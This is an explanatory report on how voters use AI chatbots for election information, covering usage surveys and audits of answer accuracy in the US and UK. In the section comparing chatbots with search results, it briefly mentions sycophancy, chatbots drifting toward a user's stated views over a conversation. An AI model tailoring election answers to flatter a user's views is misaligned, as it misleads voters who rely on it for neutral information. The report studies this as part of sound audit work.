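# Voters Asking Chatbots About Elections: Effects on Campaign Information, Voting Decisions and Trust

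## What happens when a voter asks a chatbot about an election?

A chatbot is a general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok, that answers questions in conversation. Some people ask chatbots how to register to vote, who is running, whether a rumour about a candidate is true, and sometimes which candidate to choose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that before the 2026 mayoral primary in Los Angeles, Claude advised one voter to back the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a City Council member.

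A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that a company trains on very large amounts of text and that writes answers word by word. An LLM on its own contains no official register of candidates or map of polling places. The answer a voter gets depends on the wording of the question, the instructions the company adds, and any web pages the chatbot fetches before it replies.

### The campaign information environment

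The campaign information environment consists of the sources from which voters learn about an election and the parties, media, companies and officials that shape those sources. For most of the twentieth century, voters learned from newspapers, radio, television, party leaflets, canvassers, election office notices and friends. Search engines then let voters look things up themselves, although the ranking of results still influenced them. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that a result's rank affects how credible users find it, though some of that literature concludes that worries about search engines and elections are overstated. Social media added targeted political messages, and in 2016 Russian misinformation campaigns used it to reach millions of American voters.

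Voting guides are a smaller source of election information. American non-profits publish sample ballots, and millions of Germans and Dutch people use voting advice applications, questionnaires that rank parties by how closely their positions match the user's. In *Polistemics*, a test of how LLMs relay party positions, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) argue that LLMs now select and frame political information for citizens, a job that news media and search engines used to do.

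There is some demand for help with that job. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), an American opinion survey, 49 percent of respondents said it was easy to find factual information, but only 37 percent said it was easy to know whether information is true.

### From the question to the answer

Suppose a voter types "Who is on my ballot at this address?" and adds a street and a town. The chatbot needs the address because an American ballot combines congressional, state, county and school districts with different borders. If the voter leaves it out, the chatbot has only a rough location. ChatGPT estimates a user's country, state or city from the internet connection, according to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, and a VPN (a service that routes traffic through another place) can make the estimate wrong. Even the correct city is often not specific enough, since large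 cities span several congressional districts. Ballotpedia's *Sample Ballot Frequently Asked Questions* warns that even its purpose-built lookup tool may show the wrong district to people who live near a border.

The company then places its own hidden text, called the system prompt, ahead of the voter's. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply recent facts and encourage habits such as discussing topics objectively. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) adds that these prompts include explicit instructions on political neutrality. They also fill gaps in the training text. The programmer Simon Willison found that the prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was the current president, because the model otherwise tended to deny it. Anthropic dropped the line for version 4.7, whose training text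 extends to a later date. Anthropic publishes the prompt it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions for chats with search. The unpublished versions are the ones that matter for most questions about a current ballot.

Many chatbots also store facts about the user from earlier conversations. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude's memory is on by default for individual accounts, but it leaves out topics such as health or beliefs unless the user opts in. ChatGPT may use saved memories when it turns a question into a web search. In OpenAI's example, a user who has mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and ChatGPT searches for vegan restaurants in that city. If a voter has moved and asks about "my ballot" without giving the new address, a search based on the saved one could return candidates from the old district.

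The chatbot then either searches the web or answers from its training text alone. That text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, so it omits candidates who filed later. In a test that Anthropic designed and ran itself, two of its models searched the web for 92 and 95 percent of more than 600 prompts about the 2026 midterms. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports an audit, a test in which researchers put a fixed set of questions to chatbots and score the answers against a reference. Even with web search switched on, a fifth of the English answers from DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, drew on past election cycles.

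When the chatbot does search, it looks for web pages and writes its answer from what it finds, a process called web retrieval. ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more shorter queries, sends them to outside search providers, and may send narrower queries after seeing the first results. Google's version splits a complex question into several parallel searches and merges the results into one answer, as Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reported from an interview with a Google search director. When a voter asks what is on their ballot, one search has to establish their district and the others look up the races in it. If the first search gets the district wrong, the answer may accurately describe races the voter can't vote in.

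For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, a Washington Post investigation, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for guides to addresses in every US county. About half of the guides gave no congressional district, and 22 percent of those that did gave the wrong one. The reporters traced one of ChatGPT's errors, for an address in Burke County, Georgia, to a small voter-guide site that had the county in the wrong district. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop" and labels much of its content as AI-generated, has since corrected the entry.

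Small sites can have this much influence because reliable pages about local races are scarce. The United States has more than 500,000 elected officials, and Ballotpedia covers local elections only in the 100 largest cities. A subject with few reliable pages is called a data void, and a rural school board race can easily be one. Companies have tried to fill the gap by getting data directly. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT has, since October 2026, drawn on Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles voting information with state and local officials. The data cover elections in jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide (2026), so they leave out the smallest towns. The Post found significant errors at companies that had announced such partnerships.

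Then the LLM writes the answer, and it can introduce new errors even when the names are right. For an address in Wyoming, Claude produced a US Senate race between Curt Meier and Ana Cordova. Both are real candidates in 2026, but Meier is running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. For an address in Missouri, ChatGPT included a Senate race that does not exist this year.

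Thin or conflicting source material makes it harder for a chatbot to answer well. Peters and colleagues gave three LLMs passages about German parties' positions and had other LLMs score the replies for faithfulness, impartiality and suitable caution. The average score was 97 percent with a clear passage, 86 percent when the researchers removed the relevant passage, and 80 percent when they added a contradictory one.

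A chatbot's answer is incomplete if its statements are true but it leaves out something the voter needs. A voter may notice an invented Senate race, but a missing one is harder to spot because nothing in the answer shows the omission. Lists of candidates are especially prone to this problem. *AI and Elections* (2026), from the American non-profit States United, describes ChatGPT answers that named real candidates for governor of Arizona but never the whole field. At least nine candidates had declared, and filing was still open.

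Answers usually come with links and some form of warning. OpenAI advises users to open the cited page and check that it supports the answer. Claude shows a banner that directs people to TurboVote, a non-partisan service from Democracy Works. In the Post's test, advice to consult the official lookup tool often came after hundreds of words of partly wrong detail, and Jevin West, a misinformation researcher at the University of Washington, told the reporters that disclaimers have limited effect. Chatbots refer voters to officials most often when they cannot answer the question. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 88 percent of its answers about the nearest polling place, which it could not look up, and in 34 percent of its other answers.

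### What differs from a page of search results

A chatbot chooses and weighs sources and returns a single written answer, whereas a search engine returns a list of links and leaves the voter to decide which to trust. The chatbot's answer may still include links, but people use them less. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, found that people who saw a machine-written summary on a Google results page clicked through to other websites less often than people who saw no summary.

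In early February 2026, while States United was collecting answers, Google began to replace its written summaries on election questions with lists of links, which allowed a comparison of the two formats. The summaries had averaged about 225 words and 3.7 sources, and 56 percent of them mentioned an official state election site. The lists averaged 9.6 sources. States United scored them at zero for referrals, because they contained no text that could recommend a site, and concluded that voters had lost guidance. That score is a little harsh, since the lists collected without a signed-in account held on average 1.6 links to state government pages, though voters had less help in choosing among the links.

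The second difference is that a voter can hold a conversation with a chatbot. They can ask for the ballot, then for the candidates' views on schools, then for a recommendation, and each reply builds on the earlier ones, including any mistakes in them. Long exchanges can also allow sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with the views the user has shown. De la Fuente and colleagues caution that a conversation could shift a model toward the user's views, which their audit could not detect because it used single questions.

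Answers also vary with the person asking. Cen and colleagues put more than 12,000 questions to 12 LLMs almost daily between July and November 2024, sometimes adding a line such as "I am a Democrat". Every model they analysed for this effect responded to such cues to some degree. Those models are long out of date, and few people state their party so directly, but chatbots now draw personal details from stored memory without the user having to type them. Search engines also personalise results, so chatbots differ from them in degree.

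Voters who ask a chatbot the same question may get materially different answers, because an LLM picks its words partly at random. Companies also change their systems without notice. Cen and colleagues recorded both slow drift and abrupt shifts in the answers, some of which matched no announced update.

Finally, chatbot answers leave no public record. Anyone can read a newspaper's mistake, and a party can answer a rival's leaflet, but a chatbot's answer appears only on one voter's screen. Targeted social media advertising raised a similar problem earlier. Election officials have no way to learn how many voters received a wrong deadline. Researchers try to reconstruct what voters see by asking the questions themselves. However, de la Fuente and colleagues reached five of their six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the hidden instructions and election safeguards of the consumer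 apps.

### AI summaries

Many people see these answers without opening a chatbot or asking for them, because search engines show AI summaries, which are machine-written answers, above their ordinary results. In August 2026, 77 percent of US adults came across these summaries at least sometimes, and 59 percent did so often or extremely often, up from 45 percent a year earlier (Eddy 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Eddy notes that the rise may mean summaries have become more common, people notice them more, or both. By comparison, about half of US adults use chatbots for any purpose (Van Green 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

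The 77 percent figure covers all kinds of searches, and exposure on election topics could well be lower. Google's switch to plain links in February seemed to affect election questions more than others, and it came and went from day to day. So whether a voter searching for a candidate sees a summary depends on a setting that Google can change overnight.

### Five kinds of question

Voters' questions fall into five kinds, which differ in where a correct answer could come from.

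| Kind of question | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Voting logistics | "What ID do I need, and by when must I register?" | The election office's current rules |
| Who is standing | "Who is on my ballot at this address?" | The official list of candidates for each district |
| Where candidates stand | "What does she want to do about rents?" | Manifestos, speeches and voting records, with some interpretation |
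| Whether a claim is true | "Did they really close the drop boxes?" | Evidence, which may be incomplete or in dispute |
| Whom to vote for | "Which of these two should I pick?" | Nothing outside the voter's own priorities |

Voting logistics covers practical matters such as identification, polling places and postal voting. These questions have the most clear-cut answers, and a mistake can make someone miss a deadline or have their ballot rejected, and so lose their vote. Answers become harder to mark right or wrong further down the table. For the last kind of question, researchers cannot do so at all and can only judge whether an answer fits what the voter wants and treats the parties evenly.

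In October 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, used a similar division when it surveyed people who ask chatbots about elections. The news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) lists four of the five kinds among the purposes respondents gave. Instead of who is standing, it lists candidates' lives and careers.

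## How many voters ask chatbots about elections, and what do they ask?

In mid-October 2026, 8 percent of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. Other American and British polls from 2026 produced figures between 9 and 29 percent. Much of the spread is because the pollsters asked different questions and chose their respondents differently.

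### Surveys in the United States

Pew has the best sample. Van Green reports that it surveyed 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October, all members of its American Trends Panel. Pew recruits this standing group at random, so nobody joins by clicking on an advertisement. Interviewers telephoned 236 of the respondents, which helps to cover people who are seldom online. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* gives a margin of error of plus or minus 1.5 percentage points.

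That margin accounts only for random sampling error. The cumulative response rate was 3 percent, so about 97 of every 100 people Pew first selected never joined the panel, later left it or didn't answer this time. Weighting the answers by age and other traits corrects for some of the bias this can cause. But if people who avoid surveys also tend to avoid chatbots, 8 percent is a little too high.

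Eight percent of adults is about 20 million people, or 15 percent of chatbot users. Two years earlier, 2 percent of Americans had used ChatGPT for election information, according to a 2024 Pew survey cited in the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. That survey question covered only ChatGPT, so the two results are roughly comparable at best.

Pew's fieldwork ended 16 days before polling day, so the 8 percent does not include voters who first sent a chatbot a photo of their ballot on the last weekend. Two weeks after the vote, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still relied on Pew's October figure.

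Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes an earlier poll about voters' intentions. The polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters two questions online from 5 to 10 May. Fifty-eight percent said they were very unlikely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and 15 percent said they were very or somewhat likely to. The second figure was much higher for news articles (68 percent), Google Search (62 percent) and conversations with friends, family or colleagues (62 percent). People often predict their own behaviour badly, and the election was still six months away. Change Research also recruited respondents through digital advertisements and text messages, which favours people who spend a lot of time on their phones.

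In the same month, the Rainey Center, an American policy organisation, asked voters whether they had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or to make a decision as a voter. Nine percent said they had, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter post by the person who ran the poll. The question was broader than Pew's, covering all of politics and any time in the past, so a much higher figure would not have been surprising. The post gives no sample size, and the close match with Pew's figure could be chance.

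### Surveys in the United Kingdom

The most cited British figure comes from *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the general election of 4 July 2024. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. Of the respondents, 1,024 had used a chatbot, and 32 percent of those, or 13 percent of all eligible voters, had used one for "UK current affairs or political issues" in the run-up to the election.

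The 13 percent could include people who asked about a rail strike or a war in the news, although the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* (2025), describes them as seeking information "directly relevant to their electoral choice". Only 9 percent of the same respondents named chatbots as a source of political information over the previous four weeks, against 54 percent for television and 29 percent for internet search. So 13 percent is probably an upper estimate of how many voters consulted a chatbot about that election. Four in ten of the 13 percent thought using chatbots had influenced their voting intentions, and most of those said it had encouraged them to vote.

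British pollsters asked again around the elections of 7 May 2026, when voters chose the Scottish and Welsh parliaments and many English councils. The think tank Demos found that 20 percent of UK adults, which it put at more than 10 million people, had used "an AI chatbot or AI search service" to find information about these elections, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* (2026). The polling firm Opinium collected the answers online from 2,005 adults between 30 April and 6 May, according to its *AI, elections and online misinformation* (2026). The 20 percent figure looks high, since not every part of the country voted that day.

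The Scottish figure is higher still. *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey conducted with the polling firm Survation in the week before the Scottish vote. Seventy-one percent of respondents had never used a chatbot for election-related purposes, so up to 29 percent had. Each particular use was much less common. About one in ten had used a chatbot to look up party policies, and similar shares had used one to read about candidates or leaders or to check a political claim. Seven percent had used one to help them decide how to vote.

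The last British survey covers politics more generally. For *How AI is shaping elections*, Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen (2026) surveyed 2,137 UK adults, matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Twenty percent used chatbots to find political information, and 25 percent got some from AI Overviews, Google's AI summaries. Thirteen percent had used AI for information on elections or electoral processes.

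| Survey as reported by | Who answered, and when | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Green | 5,273 US adults, October 2026 | Using a chatbot now for information on the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Anchor Change | US voters, May 2026 | Ever using AI tools to learn about politics or decide as a voter | 9% |
| Caucus AI | 1,892 registered US voters, May 2026 | Being likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
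| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,499 eligible UK voters, July 2024 | Using a chatbot for current affairs or political issues before the election | 13% |
| Yousefi and colleagues | 2,137 UK adults, 2026 | Using AI for information on elections or electoral processes | 13% |
| Local Government Lawyer | 2,005 UK adults, April and May 2026 | Using a chatbot or AI search service for the May elections | 20% |
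| Luxton and colleagues | People in Scotland, week before the May 2026 vote | Any use of a chatbot for election purposes | up to 29% |

### Who asks

In most of the surveys, younger people were more likely to ask chatbots about elections. In Pew's October survey, 11 percent of adults under 50 were using chatbots for election information, compared with 4 percent of those 50 and over. In the Change Research poll, 21 percent of voters under 35 planned to use them for this, compared with 8 percent of those over 65. A quarter of Scots aged 25 to 34 said they used AI often or very often for campaign information, while nearly nine in ten of those over 65 said they never did.

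Only Yousefi and colleagues found no significant difference between age groups, possibly because of their sample. Ninety-three percent of their respondents had used a chatbot, so the survey can have included very few of the older people who avoid chatbots. Pew noted that the age gap in election use broadly follows the gap in chatbot use generally. Both results would make sense if age mainly affects whether people use chatbots at all, and has much less effect on whether chatbot users ask about politics.

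Other differences are smaller or rest on a single poll. Men were slightly ahead of women in both countries, by 17 to 13 percent in the Change Research poll and 23 to 18 percent in Yousefi and colleagues' survey. Voters of colour in the United States were more likely than white voters to plan to use a chatbot (21 percent against 12). Party made little difference. Republican and Democratic voters were two points apart, and in Britain between 21 and 24 percent of Reform UK, Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat supporters used chatbots for politics, though only 14 percent of Green supporters did.

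Caucus AI calls the 15 percent "potentially decisive" because a small group can settle a close race, but its own data make that less likely. Only 9 percent of voters who were undecided about Congress expected to use a chatbot, a smaller share than among people who already supported a party. Undecided voters were also less likely to consult every other source on the list, so the gap reflects their lower interest in politics more than their attitude to chatbots. Still, most of the people asking chatbots about candidates had already chosen a party in May. Their questions may matter more in primaries and local contests, where a party label doesn't settle the choice.

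### What they ask

Pew let respondents who used chatbots for the elections give more than one purpose. Seventy-six percent wanted candidates' positions on issues, 71 percent wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 65 percent wanted information about candidates' lives and careers. Forty percent wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for, and the same share asked about voting logistics. These percentages are based on 427 people, with a margin of error of plus or minus 5.7 points. Forty percent of this group is about 3 percent of all US adults.

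That is a modest number for questions about voting logistics, given how many people find such information hard to get. AP-NORC (2026) found that since 2024 the share of US adults who think it is easy to find out how to register had fallen from 71 to 63 percent, and the share who think it is easy to find out how to cast a ballot had fallen from 63 to 54 percent. Few of the people who struggle appear to have turned to a chatbot, at least by mid-October.

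Fact-checking is near the top of nearly every list of political uses of AI. It was the most common use in Yousefi and colleagues' survey, at 36 percent, and most of the claims people checked came from social media. In the Rainey Center poll, 43 percent of the voters who had used AI for political information, or might, named fact-checking as a purpose, and 44 percent named summaries of news or political topics.

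Researchers with access to chat logs can see what people typed instead of relying on what they remember typing. Jonathan Nagler, a political scientist at New York University, examined conversations with Grok and a collection of user-donated ChatGPT conversations called WildChat. Bode and Groome, reporting from a conference held days before the midterms, write that between 5 and 18 percent of the queries were political. Factual questions, such as the date of the election, were much more common than requests for a judgement, such as whom to vote for. People who donate their conversations, or who choose Grok, may not resemble other users. Nagler's result is compatible with Pew's 40 percent because he counted queries and Pew counted people. A voter who asks ten factual questions and then one for advice adds only one judgement query to the log, but counts in the survey as someone who sought advice.

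The two types of question also overlap in practice. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes a libertarian in Atlanta who asked ChatGPT which candidate in Georgia's primary was the most libertarian. It resisted at first, but when he told it to go by the candidates' voting history, it suggested Brad Raffensperger, who was running for governor. His question about candidates' records led to a recommendation. A man in California uploaded his ballot, which listed 61 candidates for governor, asked Claude which ones best matched his values, and filled it out in under half an hour. A voter in Baltimore photographed his ballot, asked for bullet points on each candidate, and checked some of the links. This took him an hour, compared with about 20 hours of research for the previous election.

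Voters interviewed for NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) used chatbots to learn about down-ballot contests that get little news coverage, make tables comparing candidates for governor, and check viral claims. One of them, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours with ChatGPT. He asked for a list of every race on his ballot, described his political principles, and then went through the Senate candidates issue by issue, asking most of the five kinds of question in one session. Reporters looked for people who use AI to help them vote, so these stories show the range of uses but not how common each one is.

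People who use chatbots to save time probably account for some of this. Among Scots who had used AI for political information, 44 percent said they did so because it was faster than other sources, and 36 percent because it was easier.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of chatbot use depend heavily on how often someone must use one to be counted. In a Pew survey from August 2026, 3 percent of US adults often got news from chatbots, 12 percent sometimes did and 20 percent rarely did, according to *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026). The share who get news this way could therefore be reported as 3, 15 or 35 percent. Haner uses 15 percent, up from 9 percent a year earlier, and adds that only 1 percent of adults prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news. The 29 percent in Scotland includes everyone who didn't say "never" and is comparable to the 35 percent.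 Pew's election question asked only about current use, so it leaves out anyone who had tried a chatbot for election information once in the spring.

Estimates also depend on the subject a survey asks about. Surveys about news, politics or current affairs count people who never asked a chatbot about a candidate or a polling place. In Yousefi and colleagues' data, 20 percent used chatbots for political information and 13 percent had used AI for elections or electoral processes.

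The percentages also depend on which group is being counted. The Institute's 2024 figures of 32 percent of chatbot users and 13 percent of all eligible voters describe the same respondents. States United, in its report on election answers, cites a June 2026 Pew survey as showing that four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information. NPR reports 42 percent from the same research, but as a share of chatbot users, which would be about a fifth of adults. Either way, the figure covers searches on all subjects, so it can't be used as an estimate of election use.

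Differences between the samples may explain more than any of this. Yousefi and colleagues compare their 20 percent with the 9 percent that the Institute found in 2024 for the same question, and suggest that political use of chatbots may have more than doubled. But 93 percent of their respondents had used a chatbot, against 41 percent of the Institute's. In both years, that works out to about 22 percent of chatbot users naming chatbots as a source of political information, so all of the apparent growth comes from the larger share of chatbot users in the second sample. Some of that increase is real, since many people took up chatbots between 2024 and 2026, but some is probably because the sample contained unusually few people who don't use AI. In the United States, only about half of adults use chatbots.

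Two of the election figures are also close when both are expressed as shares of chatbot users. The 13 percent that Yousefi and colleagues found among all respondents is equivalent to about 14 percent of chatbot users, and Pew found 15 percent. The questions were different and the agreement could be partly accidental, but it suggests that the survey results differ less on what chatbot users do than on how many people use chatbots.

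*The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) lists fake respondents and synthetic AI surveys among the problems that made polling harder that year. A survey that recruits through open advertisements is more exposed to fake respondents than a panel whose members Pew selects itself. Nobody has shown how much these problems affected the polls on chatbot use.

Some people read AI answers without knowing it. Most of the voters who planned to use Google Search to learn about candidates would have thought of it as searching, even if they read only an AI summary. Demos included AI search services in its question, so some of its 20 percent may be people who noticed a summary above the search results. Pew asked about chatbots and summaries separately, and Eddy reports that 9 percent of adults weren't sure how often they saw summaries.

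### A defensible range

A reasonable estimate is that 8 to 15 percent of U.S. adults asked a chatbot about the 2026 elections. The lower end is Pew's count. The upper end allows for people who started after mid-October or stopped before then, and it matches the share who said in May that they planned to ask. A survey that counted anyone who asked even one question during the year could well find more than 15 percent, as the one in Scotland did.

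In Britain the range is higher and less certain, about 10 to 20 percent for the May 2026 elections. The lower end is the share of Scots who used a chatbot for any one purpose, such as reading about party policies, and the upper end is the Demos figure, which includes AI search. We can't infer much from these two countries about voters elsewhere, especially where chatbots are less common or work less well in the local language.

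Estimates of how many people asked chatbots for help deciding how to vote are closer together, at about 3 percent of adults in the United States, 4.5 percent in Yousefi and colleagues' British sample and 7 percent in Scotland. The share could grow, since 14 percent of the British sample were open to asking in future.

Exposure to AI summaries on election topics is much harder to measure. A quarter of Yousefi and colleagues' respondents knew they got political information from AI summaries, but that figure misses people who read a summary without realizing what it was. The 77 percent of Americans who see summaries at least sometimes is probably too high an estimate, because it covers all subjects. The true share probably lies between the two, which would still make summaries a more common source of machine-written election information than chatbots.

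## How often do chatbots give wrong or incomplete voting information?

In early 2024, during the US presidential primaries, AI experts and election officials from both parties tested how five LLMs answered voters' questions. They judged half of the answers inaccurate, according to Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries*. Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral did worse than Claude and GPT-4. Fortune (2024) published a report that such answers threatened to disenfranchise voters. AI Democracy Projects (2024), the collaboration behind the test, also warned that hundreds of small mistakes could gradually make voting look so complicated and contradictory that people give up.

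Companies have since replaced all five models, and the replacements do much better on the basics. Two American audits from 2026, which used different questions and methods, found that 12 and 14 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Failure rates in other audits from the past year range from 0 to 90 percent, largely because the audits asked about different things and counted failure differently.

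### Questions about how to vote

States United found the lowest error rates. In September and October 2025, it collected 497 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries in six states and checked each factual claim, such as a registration deadline, against official state websites. It found errors in 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's. It repeated the test in January and February 2026 with 402 answers in three of those states and found no errors.

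That is a real improvement, though the count of zero errors slightly overstates it. At least 79 of the 402 answers were only lists of links from Google, which contain no statements that could be wrong. Finding no errors in the remaining answers, at most 323, is still compatible with a true error rate of about 1 percent. The second round also tested half as many states, which may explain some of the improvement.

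The most detailed audit of chatbot answers about voting procedure comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation. In June 2026, after consulting current and former election officials, de la Fuente and colleagues wrote 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, seven of them the same in every state and eight about the state's own rules. They added five questions per state based on false or misleading claims. Six models answered all of the questions in English and Spanish, giving 2,400 answers. For the ordinary questions, the researchers compiled a full correct answer to each from official sources. An LLM then flagged possible problems in each reply, and seven analysts made the final judgement.

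An answer got full marks if it was current, correct and complete. In English, 71 percent of answers to ordinary questions got full marks, 16 percent were incomplete, and 12 percent were outdated or plainly inaccurate, in about equal parts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got full marks 89 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84 percent. The other four models (Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark) scored between 61 and 66 percent. Each model answered only 150 ordinary questions in English, so chance alone could move a score by about 8 points in either direction. That is too little to explain the gap between the top two models and the rest, but it could explain the differences among the other four.

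Accuracy varied about as much by state as by model. In Georgia, 7 percent of answers were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 28 percent in Ohio. ISD chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, so its rates are probably higher than the national average.

The way a voter phrases a question also affects the answer. Utah asks voters for four digits of identification on a postal ballot, but in 2026 officials can still accept a ballot without them by checking the signature. When ISD asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When it asked three broader questions about postal voting, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and 4 of those 9 explained that officials could check the signature instead. A voter who doesn't know about the rule is unlikely to ask about it directly.

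The other audit of voting procedure is much larger. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on more than 150,000 answers from seven chatbots and search services about 63 close races. Gardner's non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the study from the consultancy Dewey Square Group. NPR covered it the day before the election in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The researchers copied their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording is close to what people type.

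In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or got a fact wrong, including 5.9 percent that could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The rate of wrong or outdated answers was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Across questions of every kind, including those about candidates and their policies, 5.1 percent of answers contained a clear factual error. Gardner published these interim figures before the full methodology.

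### Answers in Spanish

Every model in the ISD audit did worse in Spanish. The share of answers with full marks fell from 71 to 55 percent, and the share that was outdated or inaccurate rose from 12 to 18 percent. GPT-5.5 fell the least, from 89 to 82 percent. Muse Spark fell from 61 to 38 percent, and DeepSeek fell to 40 percent.

Nearly two thirds of the drop came from incomplete answers, which got the core right but left out a deadline or an accepted form of identification. Even for "Can I vote by mail?", one of the simplest voting questions, only 42 percent of the Spanish answers were correct and complete, 35 percentage points lower than in English. Literal translation caused some of the problems by blurring the difference between a polling place and a county election office. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so brevity can't explain the gap. Stricter coding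 of the Spanish answers doesn't seem to explain it either, because the analysts reviewed 300 answers side by side from the cases where the two languages differed most and corrected for differences in coding.

Gardner's study tested Spanish versions of four questions on the same services in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. Of the voting answers, 32 percent were refusals, error messages or blank, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. Only 15 percent of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers were pages in Spanish, so a Spanish speaker who followed a link to check an answer would usually land on a page in English.

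The weakness probably extends beyond Spanish and beyond elections. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions drawn from same-day reporting by six of the BBC's regional news services. All six did worst in Hindi, with 79 percent accuracy compared with 89 to 91 percent for the other services. When they answered in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

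### False claims about elections

Chatbots handled election rumours much better than they handled procedural detail. ISD asked leading questions based on claims such as that noncitizens vote in large numbers or that officials tamper with voter rolls. The models refuted the claim in 91 percent of English answers and 89 percent of Spanish ones. They endorsed it in 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones, and no model suggested any action that could disrupt an election. Most of the remaining answers took no clear position. Muse Spark gave such answers to 22 percent of the English questions and Gemini to 18 percent, while no other model did so more than 4 percent of the time. An LLM scored all the answers, and analysts who checked 5 percent of them by hand estimated its accuracy at 92 to 100 percent.

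The models did best on specific stories about past fraud and less well on open-ended worries such as the security of voting machines. Only Grok refuted a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting and returning other people's ballots) in North Carolina. A hedged answer may have been defensible, because state officials threw out a 2018 congressional result over illegally handled absentee ballots.

Chatbots did much worse in a test by NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources. It asked ten chatbots about controversial news topics and found that they repeated false claims 35 percent of the time, up from 18 percent a year earlier. One likely reason for the difference is that the rumours in ISD's test were older. Fact-checkers had written about them for years, and the chatbots relied heavily on news coverage in their answers. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact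 found that several models initially made errors about a fake Ryanair picture and a miscaptioned video of the Green Party, but all of them answered correctly once Full Fact had published articles about the two items.

So chatbots would probably handle a rumour that starts in the last days of a campaign less well than ISD's 91 percent suggests. ISD tested only single questions and calls its results an "encouraging best-case scenario".

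### Candidates and districts

Chatbots do worst at listing candidates. When States United asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT's list was incomplete 88.9 percent of the time. The rate was 35.7 percent for attorney general and 28.6 percent for secretary of state. Google's summaries left out candidates in 43 to 44 percent of answers for each of the three offices. These percentages may rest on as few as 14 answers each (5 out of 14 is 35.7 percent), so the differences between offices are rough.

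The size and stability of the candidate field greatly affected how complete the answers were. Every written answer about Arizona's crowded and still changing race for governor was incomplete, compared with 78 percent in Michigan and 44 percent in Pennsylvania. States United concluded that the weakness is structural, because systems that fetch web pages periodically will always lag behind a changing list of candidates.

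That explanation can't cover everything, since the Washington Post's investigation appeared at the end of October, when the lists were final. For every 100 of the more than 3,000 guides that Schaul and Duncan collected, the results on congressional districts look like this:

| Out of 100 guides | Number |
|---|---|
| Name no congressional district | 48 |
| Name a district | 52 |
| Of those, name the wrong one (22 percent of 52) | about 11 |
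| Of those, name the right one | about 41 |

A voter had about a 41 percent chance of getting the right district. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ gave the wrong district for more than a fifth of addresses. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity gave the wrong district least often, but only because they usually named no district. An audit that counts only false statements would score them well even though they often omit the fact that determines which House candidates a voter can choose from.

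A chatbot that gets a voter's district wrong can also name the wrong candidates. Google's AI Mode placed a Maryland address in the 5th congressional district instead of the 4th, then described a race between Representative Steny Hoyer and an unnamed Republican, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January. Alexa listed Senator Chuck Schumer's New York seat, which is not up for election in 2026.

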